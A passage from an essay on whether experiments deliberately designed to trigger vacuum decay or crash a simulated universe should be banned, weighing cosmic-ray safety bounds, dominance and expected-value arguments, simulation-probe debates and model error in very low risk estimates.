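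The word "reliably" also matters. Someone who believed that a civilization could trigger the decay once in a thousand attempts might honestly have answered 0%, even though a single success would be catastrophic.

*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 post, puts the chance of a deliberate trigger at about 25% and shows how it reaches that number. It starts with a 90% chance that better measurements would confirm the Standard Model's prediction of a metastable vacuum, and an 80% chance that the model can be trusted at the high energies involved, which together make about 70%. It gives a separate 80% chance that the vacuum is metastable because of quantum gravity, the unknown theory that should take over at still higher energies.

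| Route | Chance that the vacuum is metastable in this way | Chance that an advanced civilization could trigger it, if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs field, by arranging the bosons | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Higgs field, by making tiny black holes | 70% | 20% × 30% = 6% | 4% |
| Quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |

In the second row, 20% is the chance that tiny black holes would set off the decay at all, which physicists dispute, and 30% is the chance that anyone could make them. The two Higgs routes come to about 11%, which the author gives as 10%. The chance that at least one of the Higgs and gravity routes is open is then

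1 − (0.90 × 0.84) ≈ 24%.

Most of this comes from the last row, which has the least support. The author prefaces its 20% with "If forced to guess" and knows of nobody who has studied the question in detail. The Higgs estimates rest on better understood physics, and the author is pessimistic about those approaches. Ordinary ways of making a thousand Higgs bosons would bury them in debris from failed collisions, and the cleaner way would require quantum states that the author calls "completely fantastical". The post doesn't discuss the scheme that Strumia simulated for his update, so 10% may be slightly low for the first row, though Strumia's own caveats are a reason not to raise it much.

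The post and the survey differ mainly over whether the vacuum is metastable, which the post's author considers about 90% likely. If it is, the post implies a chance of a little over a quarter that someone could trigger its decay, and the corrected survey average is about the same. That agreement shouldn't count for much, because few respondents chose a number near the average.

All of these figures apply to a very advanced civilization with far more resources than the solar system can provide. By the post's estimate, an accelerator built with existing methods would have to be nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way to give a single particle enough energy to make a tiny black hole. Even then, the collisions would be so rare that the entire light of a galaxy couldn't power enough of them. An attempt to trigger the decay this decade would have a chance of success many orders of magnitude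 below 25%, and nobody has published a serious estimate of it.

### Why colliders are safe

Physicists worried about causing vacuum decay by accident almost as soon as they had worked out how it would happen. Okun and two colleagues described the decay of a metastable vacuum in 1974. Okun recalls that his back shivered when he first realized a collider might trigger it, and that he then reassured himself that every possible collision had already taken place in the early universe. A few months later he told the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who replied, "Such theoretical work should be forbidden". That rule would be much stricter than the ban. Sakharov also rejected the reassurance, because nobody had collided two lead nuclei.

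In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees strengthened the reassurance by using cosmic rays, particles that reach very high energies in space. Hut recounts in *Vacuum Stability* that they wanted to know whether future accelerators might threaten the vacuum by creating conditions that had never occurred naturally on Earth. They found that pairs of the most energetic cosmic rays had collided many times within the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. Those collisions reached about 10¹¹ GeV, several million times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. If such a collision could set off vacuum decay, the resulting bubble should already have reached us.

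The calculation covered single particles, so it did not answer Sakharov's point about lead. Hut extended it to heavy nuclei the following year. As Okun reports the result, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have collided about 10⁴⁷ times at energies of 100 GeV or more per proton or neutron. Nuclei as heavy as gold or lead are perhaps ten billion times rarer than iron, so collisions between two of them would be rarer by the square of that factor, which leaves about 10²⁷. The Brookhaven collider was to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions of gold nuclei in ten years, or one for about every five thousand trillion natural collisions.

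This reasoning has a flaw, however, which Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) try to correct in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region like ours every 10,000 years, the only people able to consider the risk would live in regions that had escaped so far, and they would all see a long history of survival. So the Earth's survival, taken alone, is poor evidence that the danger is small. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the evidence can reach only certain observers.

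The problem is easy to fix for black holes and strangelets. Other planets and old stars could have been destroyed without affecting anyone on Earth, and astronomers can see that they are intact. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because the bubble travels at nearly the speed of light and would reach us at almost the same time as any sign of it.

Tegmark and Bostrom solved this problem by using the date when the Earth formed. Suppose vacuum decay destroys regions of space at random, with an average wait of τ years. The chance that a region lasts for time t is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, nearly all observers should be on planets that formed early, because regions rarely last long enough for late-forming planets to produce any. With τ at one billion years, for example, a region is about 60 times likelier to have lasted for the first 5 billion years after the Big Bang than for the first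 9.1 billion. Yet the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, when habitable planets had been forming for a long time. By combining the survival formula with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out any τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

They then applied this to accelerators. Brookhaven's safety report had suggested that the dangerous kinds of event happen in nature at least 1,000 times as often as in the machine. If natural events destroy a region no more than once in a billion years, the machine can do so at a rate of no more than

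1 / (10³ × 10⁹) = 10⁻¹² per year.

This work is careful, and it removes the selection effect without assuming much about the physics of the decay. But its upper bound on the risk, 10⁻¹² per year, doesn't quite satisfy a risk-based rule. With eight billion people alive, that bound allows for 0.008 expected deaths a year, which is 80 times the American limit for a single rocket launch. However, the bound is derived from the weakest evidence available, and the real risk could be zero.

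### Why a deliberate trigger is different

Tegmark and Bostrom attach a condition to their bound. It holds only if events equivalent to those in the experiment happen more often in nature. The arithmetic makes clear how much depends on this. If nature produces such events k times as often as the machine does, the bound on the machine's risk is

10⁻⁹ / k per year.

For a collider, k is at least 1,000. The bound weakens as k shrinks, and for an event that has never happened in nature, k is zero and there is no bound. The paper that derives the bound states that it does not in general cover disasters that become possible only after someone develops a certain technology.

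A serious attempt to trigger the decay would be an event of that kind, because it would need about a thousand high-energy particles to meet at one point. Strumia estimates that cosmic rays have never done this. Two cosmic rays have met many times at the relevant energies, and three may have. But in his most generous estimate, each additional particle makes a meeting rarer by a factor of about 10⁴⁵ at energies near the Higgs threshold. With that factor applied for each of about a thousand particles, the time since the Big Bang is far too short for such a meeting to be likely.

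The early universe's survival doesn't show that the experiment would be safe, although Okun and several of the survey's respondents relied on it. The early universe was hot and dense, but heat raises the barrier to decay, so it could have survived even if a cold, carefully arranged wave of Higgs bosons would trigger decay. The highest temperatures are also partly conjecture. *Destroying the universe* points out that the firm evidence goes up only to a few MeV, less than a trillionth of the Higgs threshold.

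The natural record of collisions therefore looks the same whether the vacuum is stable or metastable. If it is metastable and only a thousand particles acting in step can trigger the decay, the universe should still be here, because random collisions never produce that arrangement. The record is good evidence about colliders because they do what cosmic rays do, but it is hardly evidence about a machine designed to do something else.

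Cosmic-ray collisions have already produced the conditions that the obvious experiments would create, and none has triggered vacuum decay. This is the evidence that colliders are safe, but it applies less to a deliberate trigger with each improvement to the trigger's design.

The protection still covers an incompetent attempt. Suppose someone collides pairs of protons at familiar energies, hoping to end the universe. The ban would forbid this, yet the natural record shows it is as safe as any other run of the same machine. If it is right to ban this experiment, the reason can't be that it is dangerous.

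The only remaining reassurance about a competent attempt is theoretical. Physicists can calculate that the bosons would decay too soon, that debris would swamp the wave, or that no machine could pack the particles tightly enough. These may be excellent reasons to expect failure, and with present technology they are close to overwhelming. But they come from the same extrapolated theory whose prediction of a metastable vacuum was given roughly even odds or worse by 13 of the survey's 20 respondents. If the theory is wrong, triggering decay could be easier than calculated as well as harder.

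## The dilemma: the experiment either cannot work or raises the risk

Nobody knows whether a competent attempt to trigger vacuum decay could succeed. The main argument for the ban is that nobody needs to know, because the attempt is a bad idea either way. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Either the experiment can cause the catastrophe it is designed to cause, or it cannot.
2. If it cannot, forbidding it loses nothing of value.
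3. If it can, forbidding it removes a risk of catastrophe.
4. So forbidding it is at least as good as allowing it in both cases, and better in one of them.
5. Therefore governments should forbid it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to stating this dilemma in print. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) compares trying to "hack the simulation" with trying to set off a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together. Smashing the rocks is foolish because it can't work, and it "would seem even more foolish if it did have a chance of working". Bostrom makes the remark as an aside about simulations and doesn't turn it into a rule.

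### An argument that needs no probability

Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. One option dominates another if it is at least as good however the world turns out to be, and better in at least one case. Let C be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and let r be the chance that the experiment triggers it, supposing that it is possible at all. The argument then assumes these values:

| | Catastrophe impossible | Catastrophe possible |
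|---|---|---|
| Allow the experiment | 0 | −rC |
| Forbid the experiment | 0 | 0 |

Forbidding the experiment is never worse than allowing it, whether the experiment cannot work or raises the risk, so the odds of each case don't affect the decision. A physicist who is 99.9999% sure that the vacuum is stable should make the same choice as one who thinks it is probably metastable.

This would let a legislature avoid some difficult disputes. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that no computer could simulate our universe, because a complete account of its physics would include truths that no algorithm can derive. If so, we don't live in a simulation that an experiment could crash. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that the conclusion would follow only if physical processes themselves performed computations that no ordinary computer could,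 and nobody has found a process that does. I doubt physicists will settle this soon, but the advice in the table is the same whichever paper is right.

Dominance arguments go wrong when the choice affects which column applies. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that she therefore shouldn't study. She ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing. The argument for the ban avoids this mistake, because a law can't make the vacuum more or less stable. Forbidding also has the table's best value in both columns, so allowing couldn't be the better choice even if the law did affect which column applies.

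### What a cost does to the argument

The zero in the top left corner is the weak point. Suppose the experiment has some value B when it fails, perhaps because it produces useful data. Allowing it is then better in the first column, and neither option dominates. If q is the probability that the catastrophe is possible, the overall risk is qr, and allowing the experiment has the higher expected value when

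(1 − qr)B > qrC.

For small risks this means roughly that qr is less than B/C. The probability that the argument was supposed to avoid has come back.

This is why the argument doesn't forbid ordinary colliders. The Large Hadron Collider either can destroy the Earth or can't, but premise 2 is false for it because forbidding it would lose the data physicists built it to collect. Without premise 2, the dilemma would apply to nearly every new experiment and amount to the ban on physics that Yudkowsky described in *Should We Ban Physics?* The aim-based ban avoids that result only if the experiments it covers are worth almost nothing when they fail.

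Enforcement also costs money. Suppose inspectors cost $10 million a year and prevent one attempt a year. Eight billion lives, valued at $10 million each, come to $8 × 10¹⁶, so the ban pays for itself if the attempt's chance of success is above about one in eight billion. At one in a trillion, the expected saving is only $80,000 a year. A supporter could reply that C should include future generations, which would make it far larger, or that the rule would cost less as a clause in the funding and licensing conditions that laboratories already follow. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on expected value. Premise 2 would be more accurate if it said that forbidding the experiment loses very little, but the argument would then need at least a rough claim about the odds.

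### Greene's boring and shocking results

The fullest published argument with this structure is Greene's, which is about simulation probes. It starts from Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argues that either almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can build computers powerful enough to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of them run many such simulations, or we are probably simulated ourselves. If the first two are false, simulated people will vastly outnumber everyone else, so we are probably among them. Greene takes Bostrom to recommend dividing one's confidence among the three possibilities, which gives the last about one chance in three. Bostrom now declines to give a number, though he calls the probability "substantial".

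The probe that prompted Greene's paper comes from *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012). Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, by representing a tiny region of space as a grid of points. Beane and colleagues supposed that our whole universe runs on such a grid, a cubic one, programmed in the way that takes the least computing power. On a grid, moving along a row of points is slightly different from moving along a diagonal. The difference is undetectable at ordinary energies, but it grows as a particle's wavelength shrinks towards the grid spacing.

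The best place to look is therefore among the most energetic cosmic rays. As *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains, protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts lose energy by colliding with the microwave radiation that fills space, which creates a cutoff in the energies that reach us. If the grid were coarse enough, the cutoff would depend on direction, and the highest-energy rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. Cosmic rays recorded so far show that the points of any such grid must be no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometres apart, around a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the spacing is much finer than that, the microwave radiation keeps protons from reaching us with enough energy to reveal the grid.

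Finding no cubic pattern would therefore prove little. Beane and colleagues think that only the earliest simulations would use such a crude method. Bostrom adds that a uniform grid across the observable universe would waste a huge amount of computing power, since simulators could generate only what people look at. The philosopher David Chalmers says in Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* that nobody will prove we are *not* simulated, because "any evidence that we get could be simulated".

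Another proposal has the same limitation. *On testing the simulation theory*, which Thomas Campbell and colleagues published in 2017, builds on the fact that video games save computation by drawing only what a player can see. It describes optical experiments to test whether the outcome depends on information reaching an observer rather than just a detector. Psi Encyclopedia's *Thomas Warren Campbell* relays a private report that seven experiments in Montréal falsified one version of Campbell's hypothesis. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a reference work on psychical research and nobody has formally published the results. Even if the results hold up, they don't count against Bostrom's version.

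Greene calls results like these "boring". The "shocking" result would be an anomaly showing that we are simulated, which he fears could end the simulation. Researchers might simulate history many times with small changes to find out, for example, what caused the First World War. If the people in one simulation discovered that they were simulated and changed their behaviour, that simulation would no longer be useful. Greene (2019), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, compares this to a drug trial that must be cancelled because the patients have learned who is getting the placebo.

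Greene compares running a probe to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A click is weak evidence that the gun is empty, while a shot proves that it was loaded but kills the player, who can't benefit from knowing. He concludes that probes "may have negative expected value", assuming that the destruction of our universe would be many times worse than the knowledge would be good. He denies that this is Pascal's Wager, since it uses no infinite values. In the newspaper essay, he hopes that nobody ever runs the experiments.

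Greene's general principle is that running an experiment is irrational unless it is "exceedingly improbable" that it would destroy us. This rule is based on risk, so it would permit many of the experiments that a ban on experiments designed to cause a catastrophe is meant to forbid. Greene does not propose such a general ban, and his main example, the cosmic-ray probe, is not designed to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the ban can still use his observation that some experiments produce interesting results only when they are dangerous.

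### What a null result teaches

Greene's roulette example shows how little such an experiment can reveal for the risk it takes. Suppose a revolver is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers. Pulling the trigger once carries a risk of death of 1/2 × 1/6, or about 8.3%. If the gun clicks, the chance that it is loaded falls by only about 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 5/11, or about 45.5%.

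The same reasoning applies to an experiment designed to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance, q, that the catastrophe is possible and, if it is possible, a 1% chance, r, that the experiment triggers it. Imagine 1,000 equally likely cases. The catastrophe is possible in 100 of them, and the experiment causes it in one. The other 999 cases give a null result, but the catastrophe is possible in 99 of those. The experimenters therefore run a 0.1% risk of causing the catastrophe, and a null result lowers their estimate of q only from 10% to 99/999, or about 9.9%.

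In general, the risk is qr, and the probability that the catastrophe is possible after a null result is

q(1 − r) / (1 − qr).

With q kept at 10%, the results for different experiments are:

| Chance of triggering the catastrophe, if possible (r) | Risk (qr) | Chance that it is possible, after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9% | 1.1% |

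A null result teaches more only as the experiment becomes more dangerous. The exact size of the fall is

qr × (1 − q) / (1 − qr),

and since r can't be more than 1, the fraction can't be either. The fall in the estimate is therefore never larger than the risk. Every percentage point of reassurance costs at least one percentage point of risk, however clever the design.

Repeating a safer experiment doesn't help. If the catastrophe is possible and each run independently has a 1% chance of triggering it, about 230 runs have a combined chance of 90%. Together they provide as much evidence as the single experiment in the last row of the table and are just as dangerous. At the other extreme, an experiment with an r of one in a trillion is very safe, but its null result provides almost no evidence, because we would expect that result whether or not the catastrophe was possible.

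The last row also exposes a problem for premise 2. If the catastrophe is impossible, forbidding a powerful trigger loses the evidence that would have lowered the estimate from 10% to 1.1%. The ban's supporters must concede this loss, but they can show that the evidence isn't worth the risk of obtaining it.

Let V be the value of complete reassurance, meaning a move from certainty that the catastrophe is possible to certainty that it isn't. Suppose a smaller move is worth no more than its proportional share of V. The experimenters get the reassurance only if they survive, which has probability 1 − qr, so its expected value is at most qr(1 − q)V. The expected loss is qrC. The factor qr appears in both, so the experiment is worth running only if

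(1 − q)V > C.

This condition doesn't depend on the power of the trigger or its chance of success. As long as full reassurance is worth less than avoiding the catastrophe, no value of q or r makes the experiment worthwhile. That seems a safe assumption, because the main practical use of reassurance would be to let people stop guarding against the catastrophe, and nobody should spend more on guarding against it than avoiding it is worth.

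This recovers much of what the dominance argument was meant to show, but only for experiments whose only benefit is learning whether the catastrophe can happen. It also assumes that small amounts of reassurance aren't disproportionately valuable, and a very curious physicist might dispute that.

### Crashing the simulation

In *Could We Force the Universe to Crash?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf discusses an experiment that fits the dilemma especially well. It would try to crash the computer that simulates us by overloading it with nested simulations, much as a stack overflow crashes an ordinary program. Scharf calls a crash the "neatest test" of whether we are simulated, though his tone is playful and he admits that it sounds ill-advised.

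Even if the experiment worked, the experimenters would learn very little. At best, Scharf suggests, they might have "a few microseconds of triumph" before everything shut down. Or the simulators might restore the universe from a saved copy, and the experimenters would then be unable to tell success from failure.

Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because there might be no simulation, or its computer might have plenty of memory. Scharf also imagines that the simulators might have safeguards. They might make it inexplicably impossible for us to build simulated universes, which would itself be a clue that we live in a simulation, or they might send us data from other simulations so that we believed our own were running.

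The decision is harder if someone has a better reason to build nested simulations than crashing the universe. Greene imagines Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will simulate her past life millions of times. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. He gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is in the "basement", the level of reality that nobody is simulating, and −1 if she is simulated and so ends her own existence. Not running it is worth 0 either way.

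Neither choice is better in every case, and Margaret's decision is also evidence about whether she is simulated. If she decides to run the program, the original Margaret probably did too, so millions of simulated Margarets exist and she is probably one of them. If she declines, there are probably none. Under evidential decision theory, which weighs outcomes by how likely they are given the choice, she should not run it. Under causal decision theory, which weighs only what the choice would cause, she has no stable answer on some accounts, because leaning towards either choice changes the odds that she is simulated.

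This difficulty doesn't arise for someone who wants only to crash the universe. The attempt gains nothing in basement reality and may destroy everything in a simulation, so the original table applies and the attempt is a bad choice under both theories.

### By-products and safer research

Failed experiments often produce something useful that nobody was looking for. A serious attempt to trigger vacuum decay would require better accelerators, and an attempt to crash the universe would require better computers. If the ban prevented people from developing these, premise 2 would be badly wrong.

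But most of these benefits don't depend on the attempt. The ban allows engineers to develop the accelerator, test its beams and run it at settings not meant to start the decay. It also allows computer scientists to build simulations for research. It removes only the benefits that come from trying to cause the catastrophe.

The experiment might have a few benefits even if the vacuum didn't decay. Nobody has ever brought a thousand Higgs bosons together, so physicists could learn something from the data. If a team designed its machine to collect those data and not to cause the decay, the ban wouldn't apply, and regulators would have to use a risk-based rule to decide whether the data were worth the danger. This exemption is part of the reason the ban would block little useful research. It also gives a team that does want the decay a reason to invent a second purpose, so inspectors would need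 to check what the team counted as success.

The physicists whom Stone and colleagues surveyed suggested several ways to learn more about vacuum decay, and none of those listed in the paper was to try to trigger it. This counts against the objection, which an opponent might raise, that only a real attempt can show whether the catastrophe is possible. Asked what would make them more certain about whether the vacuum is metastable, ten physicists suggested developing theories beyond the Standard Model, four suggested measuring the Higgs boson more precisely, four suggested studying the early universe, and three suggested searching for new particles. On whether technology could induce the decay, the most popular proposal was to study small, artificially induced transitions in materials such as liquid helium, which four of the eleven people who answered that part suggested.

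These methods avoid the exchange described above. If a theoretical advance lowered the estimate from 10% to 1.1%, physicists would learn as much as they would from the most powerful trigger in the table, without the 9% risk. Similarly, cosmic rays have already produced many collisions, so Hut and Rees only needed to count them. Greene applies the same standard to colliders. He writes that if one carried even a small risk of destroying the world, its supporters would have to prove that less dangerous research couldn't provide similar benefits.

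Safer research may not settle the question, because a theory can be wrong and results from liquid helium may not apply to the vacuum. But an attempt to cause the catastrophe could settle it only if it were strong enough to carry a large risk. The simulation question can also be studied through philosophical argument, which Bostrom and Greene both consider safe. People in an unsimulated world would have the same arguments, so thinking about them doesn't make a simulated history diverge from a real one.

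### Success that does no harm

Premise 3 assumes that success would be a catastrophe. An engineer with a working containment system could deny this, but the ban already leaves such a project to a risk-based rule. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) offers a more unusual denial, arguing that ending a closed simulation wouldn't kill the people in it. On this theory, what they should expect to experience next depends on their present state of mind and general rules of prediction, not on whether a particular computer keeps running. Switching off the computer would be like stopping a film, and would leave the people in the simulation essentially unaffected.

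*Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which discusses the same framework, calls the claim a "counterintuitive theory-dependent prediction" and says that it doesn't follow from physics or computer science alone. Someone who gives the theory a 20% chance of being right should reduce the estimated loss from a shutdown by only a fifth.

Greene considers two other reasons to think a shutdown would be less terrible than it sounds. The first is that conscious life would continue outside our simulation, and perhaps in other simulations very like it. He replies that the same may be true if we are not simulated, since many cosmologists believe the universe is infinite and contains other beings just like us. That possibility doesn't normally make people indifferent to the end of the world. The second reason is that the simulators might feel obliged to move us to a paradise. Greene answers that nobody can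 predict the morals of such beings, and he compares the hope to "speculative theology".

If success did no harm and brought no benefit, allowing the experiment would be only as good as forbidding it. To defeat the dominance argument, an opponent has to expect a benefit, such as a reward from the simulators. To justify the experiment, that benefit has to outweigh the chance of destruction. Greene knew of nobody who had seriously defended a probe on those grounds.

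### Would the simulators mind?

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) make a better case that a probe could succeed safely. In *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, they reply to Greene with a series of arguments, each meant to work even if the ones before it fail.

They first question whether the simulators would care only about unsimulated worlds. If there are two levels of simulation above the basement, and we are equally likely to be on either, there is only a 50% chance that our simulators live in the basement. With ten levels, the chance falls to 10%. Simulators who suspected that they were simulated themselves might be very interested in what happens when people find out they are in a simulation. They might even end simulations in which nobody seemed likely to find out.

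But Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that even if the simulators care only about basement worlds, the discovery would change little that matters to them. People would still believe in trees and birds, and would still have to deal with wars and climate change. Many people already believe an intelligent being created the world, and they still live ordinary lives. A simulation meant to study political history would therefore remain useful.

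Even if the discovery had large effects, a basement civilization could experience the same effects, for example if its scientists misread an instrument and convinced everyone that they were simulated. Simulators interested in that possibility could learn about it by watching us. Finally, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham see no reason why a probe should be more likely than anything else people do to make the program malfunction. They add that a strong precautionary principle could support probing as easily as not probing, and conclude that if someone develops a probe, we should run it.

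The first argument is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how deeply simulations are nested. Every simulated computer uses resources in the unsimulated world, and Bostrom expects that most simulated civilizations will never run simulations of their own. The second argument seems stronger, because Greene's case requires the discovery to change history enough to spoil the research. It is easy to imagine the discovery dominating the news for a year and then becoming one more strange fact about physics.

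Braddon-Mitchell and Latham say that probes would endanger a simulation only if all their arguments were mistaken. Four independent arguments, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, would all be wrong less than 1% of the time. But theirs aren't independent, because most rely on guesses about what the simulators find interesting. And 1% wouldn't satisfy Greene, who thinks that even a 0.001% chance of disaster at a collider would require extreme rewards to justify it. Still, the chance of a shutdown also depends on whether we are simulated and whether the probe would detect that, so the case against running a cosmic-ray probe looks fairly weak.

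Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* argues instead that anyone capable of simulating a planet could read Greene's warning in the newspaper and fake the results before the experiment took place. This may well be true, but faked results would make the experiment useless as well as safe, which supports Greene's view that only the dangerous results are interesting. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham present a more serious challenge, because on their account the experimenters could learn the truth and survive.

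Their reply doesn't apply to an attempt to crash the universe. It concerns what simulators would do after we made a discovery, whereas Scharf's nested simulations would exhaust the computer's memory whether or not anyone was interested in the result. Slate Star Codex also takes the danger of exhausting the memory more seriously than the danger from probes. The claim that a probe is no more likely than other activities to cause a malfunction may be true of measuring cosmic rays, but it can't be true of an experiment chosen by searching for the activity most likely to cause one.

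## How far a very low probability estimate can be trusted

Someone who wants to run an experiment designed to cause a catastrophe will probably have an estimate showing that it is safe. Suppose the estimate puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a trillion. In the earlier example, where inspectors cost $10 million a year and prevent one attempt, the ban was not worth its cost at that probability, because the expected saving was only $80,000. Supporters of the ban hold that even an estimate this low should not be enough to permit the experiment. Their best reason is model error, the possibility that the theory or calculation behind the estimate is wrong.

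### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The first term is the probability the experts report, multiplied by the chance that their argument is sound. The second is the probability of disaster if their argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose the experts report 10⁻¹², their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one-in-a-million chance if it were. Then

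P(X) = (10⁻¹² × 0.999) + (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹.

This total is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the experts lowered their estimate from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁰, the total would hardly change. The expected saving from preventing the attempt rises to about $80 million, so the inspectors are now worth their cost.

The same goes for a claim that the disaster is impossible. That makes the first term zero and leaves the second as it was.

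Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can, in general, lower a probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a trillion has almost no room to fall. They also note that their own argument might be mistaken. Even someone who gave it a 10% chance of being right should, in this example, raise the estimate from 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻¹⁰.

To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a study of retractions. It found that journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, so serious flaws are probably more common than that. For slips in arithmetic, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses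 wrong even though lives are at stake. They think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for each simple calculation in a risk assessment. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

An argument can fail in its theory or its model as well as in its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A model can also be too narrow even when the theory behind it is sound. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, were experienced physicists who knew that the stakes were high, but they left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The test yielded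 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The literature on catastrophic experiments contains errors of its own. The published version of Kent's critique gave one of the Brookhaven reviewers' bounds as twice its actual value, and he corrected it only in 2015. AI Impacts gives 10⁻⁵ as "one in ten thousand", when it is one in a hundred thousand, and the survey of physicists about vacuum decay reported an average that can't be calculated from the answers it received. None of these errors bears on whether an experiment is dangerous, which is a reason not to count every error as a serious flaw.

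### Two strangelet bounds in one paper

Later accounts differ on the bound that Dar and colleagues put on the chance of a strangelet disaster at Brookhaven. Ord and colleagues give it as 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, reports that the American judge Richard Posner cited Dar and colleagues for a bound of 1 in 5 million a year, which is a hundred times higher.

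*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* puts the chance that a single collision of gold nuclei makes a dangerous strangelet at no more than about 10⁻¹⁹. If the chance were higher, strangelets from cosmic rays would be destroying stars often enough to raise the number of supernovae by half, and astronomers would have noticed. The collider was to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of a disaster is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

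That assumes a strangelet would consume a star quickly enough for astronomers to see the result. In the paper's most pessimistic case, the process is slow and takes about a hundred times longer in a star than in the Earth. A strangelet could then destroy the Earth before the Sun does, while stars containing strangelets released the extra energy too slowly for astronomers to notice. This weakens the bound by a factor of a hundred, to 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 1 in 5 million. Dar and colleagues call this case "most unnaturally pessimistic", so it is misleading to cite it as their conclusion.

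| | Upper bound per year | Upper bound over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast destruction (main bound) | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Slow destruction | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 |

The Harvard Crimson's article on Posner's book gives an estimate of 1 in 500,000 over ten years alongside an "alternative estimate" of 1 in 500 million. The second figure appears to be the main bound expressed per year. If so, comparing it with a ten-year figure makes the gap look ten times larger than it is.

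The original says that running the collider is safe for 500 million years, or for five million in the slow case, instead of giving annual probabilities. Kent points out that this claim of safety is wrong. At 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, so the bound allows a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed within that time.

The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake. Their first version described the main bound as 10⁸ times lower than safety required, but a risk 10⁸ times higher would be 20% a year, and the Earth would probably not last long. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Their bounds from the Moon's survival are also weaker than they look. Kent explained in a 2015 note that if the risk were exactly at one of those bounds, the Moon would have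 had about a 37% chance of surviving until now, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. Bounds with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

Dar and colleagues dismiss one loophole by giving it a far smaller prior probability, around 10⁻⁴⁹. If strangelets were stable only up to about the mass of the Earth, one could consume a planet, but in a star it would stop growing, and astronomers might never detect it. Dar and colleagues consider this coincidence so improbable because the constants of the theory would have to take almost exactly the right values. Their estimate treats the constants as if they had been drawn at random from a wide range, which nobody can test. The coincidence may well be very unlikely, but the chance that this way of assigning probabilities is mistaken is much greater than 10⁻⁴⁹, so the number is no more informative than the words "very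 unlikely".

None of this means that the collider was dangerous. All these figures are upper bounds, and Kent says that if current theory is right, the true risk is zero. The reviewers relied mainly on theory. According to *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a strangelet would be dangerous only if it were long-lived even when very small, could be made in a collision, and carried a negative charge, and theory counts against each of these conditions.

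### How low is low enough

Kent also proposed a limit, based on British rules on radioactive waste disposal, which treat a risk above 10⁻⁶ a year as unacceptable even when the accident would typically kill only about five people. Killing everyone on Earth would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require a risk a billion times lower, well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then counted future people as well. If ten billion people, each living a hundred years, occupied the Earth for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ lives to lose, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² a year.

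An experiment attempted once a year with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe is a thousand times too risky by the looser of these standards, even if the estimate is exactly right. A supporter of the ban who accepts Kent's limit therefore hardly needs to argue that the model behind the estimate could be wrong.

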